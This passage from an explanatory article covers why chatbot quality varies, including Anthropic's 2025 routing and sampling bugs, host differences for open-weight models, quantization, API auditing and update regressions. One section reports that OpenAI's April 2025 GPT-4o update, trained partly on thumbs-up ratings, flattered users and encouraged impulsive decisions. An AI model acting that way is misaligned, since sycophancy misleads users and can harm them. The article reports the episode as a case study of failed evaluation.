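The routing error sent some ordinary, short requests to servers that Anthropic had set aside for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that would accept a million tokens of input. Those requests got worse answers, though Anthropic has not explained why. At first, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread over the machines, which unintentionally sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

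About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The effect was uneven because routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the server that had handled the earlier one. If each request had been misrouted independently at the initial rate of 0.8%, a programmer whose agent sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992^100), but typically only one or two. Sticky routing concentrated the bad answers on fewer people. One user could get poor answers for a whole session while another with the same model and plan noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

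The rate of misrouting also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The corrupted tokens were easier to notice. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and programmers might see obvious syntax errors in their code.

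### How the likeliest token disappeared

The fault in token selection took much longer to understand. Before Claude draws a token at random, a method called top-p sampling removes the unlikely ones. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the most likely until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Ranking is slow when a model is spread over tens of chips or more, because each chip holds part of the list. An operation called top-k is faster because it finds only the *k* most likely tokens.

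In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was 0, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. The cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computes token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. The part of the TPU that processes these lists of probabilities works natively with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. The compiler, which translates the engineers' code into the chip's instructions, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time and left others at 16. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most likely token were comparing numbers that had been rounded differently.

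A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can remove a token:

1. The true probability of "Yes" is 0.655, which is higher than that of any other token.
2. A step working in 16 bits looks for the highest probability. The nearest number that bf16 can hold is 0.65625, so it records that as the maximum.
3. A step working in 32 bits then keeps only the tokens that reach the maximum. It has "Yes" at 0.655, which falls just short, and discards it.

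If the probability had been 0.665, bf16 would have rounded it down to about 0.664 and "Yes" would have been kept, so whether a token is kept could depend on the third decimal place of a probability.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for the case of temperature 0. On August 26, 2025, they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that addressed the precision mismatch itself, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding another bug. For speed, the software used an approximate version of top-k, which could get some of the least likely candidates wrong. This is normally harmless because the model almost never picks those tokens. But a latent compiler bug sometimes made the approximation return completely wrong results, which could drop the most likely token.

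The wrong results appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic has not said why, but a likely reason is that the compiler prepares separate instructions for each batch size, so one set can be faulty while the others are correct. Because batch size depends on traffic, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on.

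Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. Complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so the company undid it there on September 12. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an interim notice from September 9, had listed Sonnet 4 as affected too, but engineers could not reproduce the bug on that model and removed the change as a precaution. The company then switched to exact top-k, which needed much less compute than when it chose the approximation, and moved some other operations to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

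### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

All three faults caused silent degradation, a fall in answer quality that triggers no error message. The servers answered every affected request, so the faults did not affect availability figures.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, speed measurements, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. These checks did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that makes a syntax error may see the error message, fix the line and still pass the test.

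The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. On the 500-task benchmark in the earlier example, a score of 80% had a standard error of 1.8 points. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers and all of those answers were wrong, the score would fall by about 0.6 points, well within the noise.

Other obstacles were organizational. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, so they often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a fault. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change because the change looked routine.

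Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones, and it added a test for unexpected characters before deployments. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on production systems and to provide better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its account of the routing error is consistent with that, though outsiders can't verify it. The assurance is less useful to users than it sounds, because a change to how the company spreads its load made the error much worse.

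### Silent errors in shared inference software

Bugs like these also occur outside Anthropic. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 929 bugs of all kinds in five widely used engines and sorted them into 28 root causes. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered only silent bugs. It found 90 in the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source engines, and studied the 70 that developers had closed. About 31% of those 70 came from the engine's general logic, 26% from its implementation of a particular model, and 25% from kernels. Another 19% were purely numerical, such as accumulated rounding errors in 16-bit calculations.

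A bug in vLLM lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a common-sense benchmark by nearly 30% without producing any error or warning. Asked for the total cost of a food delivery, a trusted implementation answered $29, while the buggy one answered $100 and showed working that looked plausible at a glance. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause, a mistake in how the engine limited how much text some layers attend to.

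Gu and colleagues built a tool that searches for such bugs by running the same weights in the fast engine and in a slow, trusted one, and comparing the intermediate results at each component. Some difference is normal, so the tool measures it against ordinary rounding:

error ratio = (fast engine's distance from the full-precision result) ÷ (trusted engine's distance from the full-precision result)

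The trusted engine also runs at low precision here, so its distance measures the effect of rounding alone. A ratio near 1 means that rounding could account for the fast engine's distance. The tool looks for the earliest component at which the ratio rises and stays high. The first component it identified was the cause in 80% of the real cases the team tried, at an average cost of about $30 per case.

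### One set of weights, many hosts

Outsiders can't compare Anthropic's server groups, but they can study open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Dozens of companies sell access to the same open-weight models. When two of them serve identical weights and get different results, the difference must come from the serving stack.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models and also sells access to them. After many complaints about how K2 handled tools on other companies' servers, it built a test, described in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The test sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's official API in two ways. The simpler measure is the share of tool calls that fit the required format, since a tool cannot use a malformed call. These are some of the results from November 15, 2025:

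| Host or engine | Well-formed calls, Kimi K2 0905 | Well-formed calls, Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A host's result on one model was a poor predictor of its result on the other. DeepInfra had a perfect result on the first model but was among the weaker hosts on the second, while AtlasCloud did much better on the second than on the first.

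The other measure is whether the host's model decides to use a tool in the same cases as the official one. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the host also made. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Running Kimi K2 0905, the host Nebius scored 50.6% and made 644 tool calls, compared with 1,274 from the official API. The scoring formula implies that Nebius made about 38% of the calls it should have made.

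To set a passing score for hosts, Moonshot compared its official API with itself. The average F1 was only 84% for K2 0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking, because sampling alone changes many decisions. It therefore accepts hosts above 80% and 73% respectively. An equivalence test needs this kind of baseline for how much a deployment varies between runs, without which a good host that scored 82% would have looked defective.

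Moonshot competes with the companies it ranks, so its results call for caution, but it published half of its test set along with the tool so that others can repeat the test. The causes it identifies are mostly mundane. Much of what makes the official service work is not included in the downloaded weights. Some hosts ran outdated software. The official API renames the labels of earlier tool calls into the form the model expects, and other hosts did not know to do this. Moonshot also advises hosts to add software that forces each call into the required format, because the model alone can't guarantee it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces problems with K2's tool calls on vLLM to old versions of the chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the layout the model learned in training.

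Moonshot has since replaced the test with a broader one. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with the K2.6 model, reports that many of K2 Thinking's odd benchmark scores came from hosts or testers using the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. The new suite includes long mathematics problems because short ones can miss faults in the KV cache.

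The same pattern appeared with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave each host the same competition mathematics problems 32 times. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists median scores of 93.3% for six hosts, 80.0% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's servers had run an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so requests for high effort ran at medium. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure also scored 93.3%.

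*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, describes a similar fault at Amazon Bedrock. Requests sent through the reseller OpenRouter lost their effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. In Epoch AI's tests of open models, the choice of host caused more variation in scores than anything else about how the testers reached the model. Some hosts returned empty or truncated replies, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Hosts were also noticeably worse at serving new models than established ones. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, so part of the variation comes from differences in availability.

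The differences persisted in autumn 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scored 15 hosts against a reference endpoint on a mix of tool use, hard questions and long documents. Most scored between 90% and 104% of the reference, but Together AI was at 81% and Google's Vertex AI at 78%. Amazon Bedrock, the weakest of the hosts on the corrected mathematics chart of August 2025, now had the highest score. Results above 100% are probably due to chance, so gaps of two or three points mean little. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the two low scores, which came more than a year after the model's release.

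### Storing weights at lower precision

When a host does worse than its rivals, customers often suspect quantization, which means storing a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, at lower precision. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the weights of Llama 3.1 70B from 140 GB to 35 GB, so they fit on one 80 GB chip instead of two. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) points out that using one chip removes the need to exchange results between chips, which can speed up the model more than the quantization itself.

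A simple scheme for *b* bits divides the range of the weights into equal steps and stores each weight as a whole number of steps:

step = largest absolute weight ÷ (2^(b−1) − 1)

stored number = weight ÷ step, rounded

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 1 and another weight is 0.2. With 8 bits, the step is 1/127, the stored number is 25, and the model uses 0.197. With 4 bits, the step is 1/7, the stored number is 1, and the model uses 0.143. Better methods choose the steps more cleverly, but 4 bits can still represent only 16 different values.

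Studies mostly agree that 8-bit formats do little harm. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarizes more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models by Kurtic and colleagues. An 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and an 8-bit integer format lowered accuracy by 1% to 3%. In *Sable* (2026), both kinds of 8-bit storage lowered the score of a 32-billion-weight model by at most 0.2 points on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, and at most 0.4 points on school mathematics. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports no harm on agent tasks for several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and a slight improvement for two of them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, although the testers used Meta's own 8-bit version.

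Losses this small are hard to measure. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and at a score of 83% the standard error is about 0.3 points, which is larger than the loss in *Sable*. Comparing the two versions question by question is more sensitive, but few customers would make the effort.

The evidence on 4-bit quantization is mixed. Kurtic and colleagues found that 4-bit weights often performed about as well as 8-bit ones. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found substantial drops on most tasks with five of the six 4-bit methods it tested, and *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found large losses on medical questions for some models but not others. Model size explains part of the difference, since larger models tolerate quantization better and Kurtic's team tested models with up to 405 billion weights.

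The quantization method also affects accuracy. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) calls an accuracy loss of up to 1% lossless, 1% to 3% fair, and anything larger risky. With 4-bit weights and plain rounding, one small model kept 95.4% of its original accuracy, and a more careful method raised that to 98.6%. Reasoning tasks stayed in the risky range even with the more careful method, probably because small errors build up over long answers.

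A customer is therefore unlikely to notice 8-bit storage, and most likely to notice 4-bit storage when a small model does long reasoning. It can be hard to find out which one a host uses. In the summer of 2024, only two of nine companies selling Llama models disclosed any optimization that changes the model's answers.

### Testing whether an API serves the model it claims

Benchmark scores are a weak way to check whether a model behaves alike on every server. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that an auditor can seldom afford to repeat a benchmark enough times to distinguish a quantized model from the original, and that a dishonest host could send only some requests to the cheaper version. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) instead compare the distributions of answers, without checking whether the answers are correct.

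Their test starts with two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the model. It gives every pair of replies to the same prompt a similarity score, which counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two deployments is then

distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the API's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

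Suppose each reply is a single word, and two replies have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30%, so two of its replies match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The API answers "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half, so two of its replies match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A reply from the trusted copy matches one from the API with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If the API also answered "Yes" 70% of the time, the distance would be 0.

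With a limited number of replies, the measured distance is never exactly 0, even for identical models. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor can mix all the replies, split them at random into two new sets and measure the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the API serves something different.

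In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test typically detected a quantized or watermarked model 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints from nine companies that sold four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed. The most expensive audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and several of Amazon's failed. All the endpoints from Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as another company's model would.

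A failed equivalence test shows that two deployments behave differently, but not that either is worse. Across pairs of deployments, the distance between their outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their coding scores. Perplexity's replies varied less than those from the original weights, but a changed sampling setting could explain this as easily as a cheaper model.

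The test can also react to trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran it on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, and it flagged the host every time. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the host only 21% of the time. Their own method ranks each reply from the API among 100 replies from a trusted copy and checks whether the ranks are spread evenly, as they should be if the models match. The missing space did not cause this method to flag the host. But neither method could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models the researchers tried.

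Sending more requests makes smaller changes detectable. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests at each check, and in a controlled trial they detected a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at the next check. They also followed Kimi K2 0905 on several hosts in November 2025. Moonshot's own endpoint never changed, while DeepInfra's changed at nearly every check. DeepInfra still had a perfect score for well-formed tool calls in Moonshot's test of the same model that month, so a host can vary a good deal in its wording and still format tool calls correctly. In December the method flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed.

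Changes to a model can be detected more cheaply with prompts on which two possible next tokens are nearly tied, since almost any change to the model affects which one it picks. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. At one of these, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion, and had noted this in its changelog.

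The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models cheaply or in countries where the makers do not sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed a check meant to identify the underlying model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that such checks are probabilistic and can't prove which model answered. They also found 187 academic papers that had used such services.

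ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are harder to audit because outsiders have no trusted copy of the models and can only compare an endpoint with its own past. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues requested the probabilities of a single token from 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Two hosts declined to share details, and one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The researchers detected no change on the 19 endpoints on OpenAI's own API, but they did detect one in GPT-4o on Azure. The method needs an API that returns token probabilities, so nobody can use it on the consumer apps.

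## Regression: when an update makes some answers worse

Even if every server behaves alike, the subscriber with the train ticket may get a different answer next month, because the company may have changed the model or the software around it. A regression is something that worked before an update and does not work after it. Ordinary software has regressions too, but its engineers can usually tell which features a change affects and test those. Updating a language model can change any of its answers, and companies mostly report the result as average scores.

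### What the average hides

Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions. The old version gets 800 right. The new one gets 740 of those right, plus 100 of the 200 the old one got wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 |

The score rises from 80% to 84%, and the company can fairly call that an improvement. But 60 questions that used to get a correct answer now get a wrong one. Researchers call each of these a negative flip, and each of the 100 newly correct answers a positive flip. The change in the score is the difference between the two:

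(100 positive flips − 60 negative flips) ÷ 1,000 questions = 4 percentage points

The score would also have risen by 4 points with 40 positive flips and no negative ones, or with 200 positive flips and 160 negative ones.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways, which are easy to confuse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all the questions, which gives 6% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the questions that the old version got right, which gives 7.5%.

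Dividing by the old version's successes better reflects what users experience, because people keep using a service for the things it does well. Suppose someone relies on ten tasks that the old version handled, and each has an independent 7.5% chance of failing after the update. The chance that all ten still work is 0.925^10, or about 46%. This user may never notice the positive flips, because they have probably stopped asking for things the service used to get wrong.

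Yan and colleagues also compare the flips with the number one would expect if the two versions' mistakes had nothing to do with each other:

relative negative flip rate = negative flips as a share of all questions ÷ (old version's accuracy × new version's error rate)

In the example, that is 0.06 ÷ (0.80 × 0.16), or about 47%. The new version broke roughly half as many working answers as an unrelated model with the same score would have.

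### How often answers flip

Sheng and Lu measured flips in five real updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each version answered every question once, at temperature 0. The table gives their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and on GSM8K, which consists of school-level math problems. Flip rates are shares of the questions the old version got right.

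| Update | Knowledge: score change (points) | Knowledge: negative flips | Math: score change (points) | Math: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

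On the knowledge test, every updated model missed about a quarter or more of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly. Qwen3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly and correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed, but the published score would reflect only the net gain of about 63. Mistral's math score rose by nearly 13 points, although the new version failed almost a quarter of the problems the old one had solved. On two sets of programming tasks, the new versions failed 10% to 25% of the tasks the old ones had solved.

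These rates are probably higher than those of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A small model that picks an option without reasoning gets some answers right by chance, and the next version may get those questions wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where the models scored little better than guessing, up to 47% of the correct answers flipped to wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) found a flip rate of more than 60% in the worst case it examined, and more flips where the new version was only slightly better than the old one.

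Some flips would happen without any update. *Exact on Paper* (2026) sent the same requests to the same model in a different order, which changes how the server batches them. The grade changed on 1.3% to 1.6% of the school math problems and on about 6% of a set of 500 harder ones. If half of those changes went from right to wrong, reordering alone would cause about ten such flips among the 1,319 school problems. Qwen3 had 31, only about three times as many as an unchanged model might produce.

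Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, separated real changes from noise with a method from clinical psychology, where therapists need to know whether a patient's new score reflects a recovery or an ordinary fluctuation. He asked each version the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and recorded how often it got each one right. Then, for each question, he calculated

reliable change index = (new share right − old share right) ÷ standard error of the difference

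An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 marks a change that chance alone would rarely produce. For the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard error was 0.055, so a question counted as changed only if the number of correct answers out of ten rose or fell by at least two.

The average score rose by 2.8 points, but while Qwen3 was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions, it was reliably worse on 12.7%. The median shift was nine answers in ten, so Qwen3 might nearly always get a question wrong that the old version nearly always got right. It gained in economics, physics and psychology but lost ground in law, so a law student who upgraded because of the higher average would have ended up with a worse assistant for law.

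Cacioli also checked how well the usual method, one answer per question at a temperature of 0, would have worked on the Llama update. A quarter of the changes it flagged were noise, and it missed 42% of the reliable changes. It can miss a change because a model's most likely answer may still be correct after the model goes from being right nine times in ten to six times in ten, even though users now get a wrong answer four times as often.

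### Training a new version without losing old answers

Flips can happen even when nothing goes wrong in training, because two training runs can make about the same number of mistakes on different inputs. Yan and colleagues describe two copies of one image classifier, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test photos. If each copy was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the test photos with no change in the score.

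The remedy that Yan and colleagues proposed starts from distillation, a technique that penalizes a new model during training for departing from the outputs of an existing one. Plain distillation would make the new version copy the old version's mistakes as well. Their variant, focal distillation, penalizes a departure more heavily where the old version was right:

total loss = ordinary training error + λ × the sum over all examples of (α, plus β if the old version was right) × distance between the two versions' outputs

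With α set to 1 and β to 5, for instance, the loss penalizes moving away from a correct old answer six times as heavily as moving away from a wrong one. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to ordinary accuracy. When the researchers retrained one network, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% of all photos, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks lowered the flip rate to 1.70%, but it took 187 million weights instead of 12 million, which would require far too much computing power for a service already short of chips.

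*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found the same problem in text classification and trained for the best accuracy while keeping the flip rate under a fixed limit. Such a limit is harder to apply to chatbots because many of their answers are neither right nor wrong. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses this in preference tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model which replies people prefer, where it is hard to judge which old replies to protect. *MUSCLE* leaves the updated model unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, to bring its answers back in line with the old version's. According to Cacioli, this removed up to 40% of the negative flips.

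Newer work applies the idea to narrower changes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that have to learn new categories. It traces many flips to small margins, where the right answer had barely outscored the runner-up and a slight change in the model was enough to reverse them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) trains a model to decline questions it can't answer, while limiting how many of its correct answers turn into refusals. AI companies make similar changes whenever they make a chatbot more cautious.

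A company can also keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the requests in three of their updates. Choosing the requests by the best available warning sign, such as the new model's low confidence, repaired 29% to 40% of the negative flips. But requests sent to the old version also lose any improvement the new one made on them, and only one of the three updates showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Sheng and Lu also picked the warning signs after seeing the results. A company would have to pay for chips to run both versions, for a benefit it could easily fail to get.

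### The argument over GPT-4 in 2023

The public argument about chatbots getting worse began in the summer of 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The researchers asked both versions whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the level of chance. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version gave only its answer, without the step-by-step reasoning. Over the same period, the accuracy of GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

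Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities mainly from pre-training, which takes months and isn't repeated for the same model. Companies then fine-tune the model, cheaply and often, which changes how it responds to a given prompt. An early version of the study had used 500 numbers, all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could test for primes and that only the guess had changed.

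They also criticized the programming test, which checked only whether a reply would run as code without any edits. The June version had started putting extra text around its code, so a correct program could count as a failure.

The 84% score comes from a later version of the prime test, with 500 primes and 500 composites, so always giving the same answer can't explain it. The most likely explanation is that the composites were easier than those used by Narayanan and Kapoor, who removed numbers with small factors. More than four in five composites in the study's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so a model that checked for those factors and otherwise guessed "prime" would score about 91% on such a test. The March version probably never could test large primes, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, but it did carry out some useful checks that the June version skipped.

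Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that it can matter little to a user whether a model has lost an ability or only changed its behavior. People spend a long time finding prompts that work, and an update can make those prompts useless even if another prompt would still get the right answer. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that OpenAI conceded at the time that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" even as most measures improved.

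A model that follows instructions better can still break a prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the trouble this caused for a company's search application and quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1. According to the guide, GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely than its predecessors and was less likely to infer unstated rules, so prompts written for older models might not work. A developer who had relied on the old model to infer a rule would now have to state it.

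### The sycophancy update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about.

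After pre-training, OpenAI trains a model on examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's own replies. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each shapes the final model.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably pushed the model further toward agreement.

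Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's internal benchmarks and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who got the new version with everyone else's. None of the evaluations the company used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, had not been looking specifically for sycophancy, but some reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

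OpenAI went with its numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was not an independent check, which was part of the problem. It counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them, so a flattering model should do well on that measure. A short test also can't show whether people will still like the flattery after a few weeks, or whether it is good for them.

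By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night its engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, which was the quickest remedy, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users.

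OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the measurements look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also admitted that it had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

The episode also shows a limit of counting negative flips, which can only be counted on questions that have a right answer. A model can become more flattering and still answer all of those questions correctly. The sycophantic version might have given the train-ticket subscriber the correct refund deadline while also praising her question.

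### The launch of GPT-5 and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and withdrew the older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Until then, subscribers had chosen from a list of models, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes the replacement as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them. The router's choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the answer needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

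On the first day, the router that switched between the models broke. Altman wrote that it had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* describes users posting examples of basic errors, including a failure to solve 5.9 = *x* + 5.11. Benchmark tests would normally miss this fault because testers usually bypass the consumer router.

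The faulty switch doesn't account for all the complaints, and OpenAI also said it would change how the router decides between the models. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) quotes Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing. He suspected, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, whose answers contradicted each other. A simpler explanation may be that similar questions fall on either side of the router's dividing line, so a user gets a careful answer one day and a hasty one the next.

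The router can also change without an announcement, because OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as how often people switch models and which replies they prefer. A question that went to the reasoning model last month may therefore go to the fast one this month, even though neither model has changed.

Many users objected less to errors than to losing GPT-4o, whose manner they liked. Goldman reports that some had treated older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. On August 8, Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Within days, subscribers could also choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, and OpenAI restored more old models, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025).

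GPT-4o's return lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, together with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed.

The 0.1% figure makes the loss look smaller than it was because it is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom don't pay and could not choose GPT-4o. It probably represents hundreds of thousands of people a day. OpenAI reported 50 million consumer subscribers among its 900 million weekly users that month. If subscribers opened the app as often as free users, the same number of people would be nearly 2% of subscribers. The share would be somewhat lower if subscribers opened it more often.

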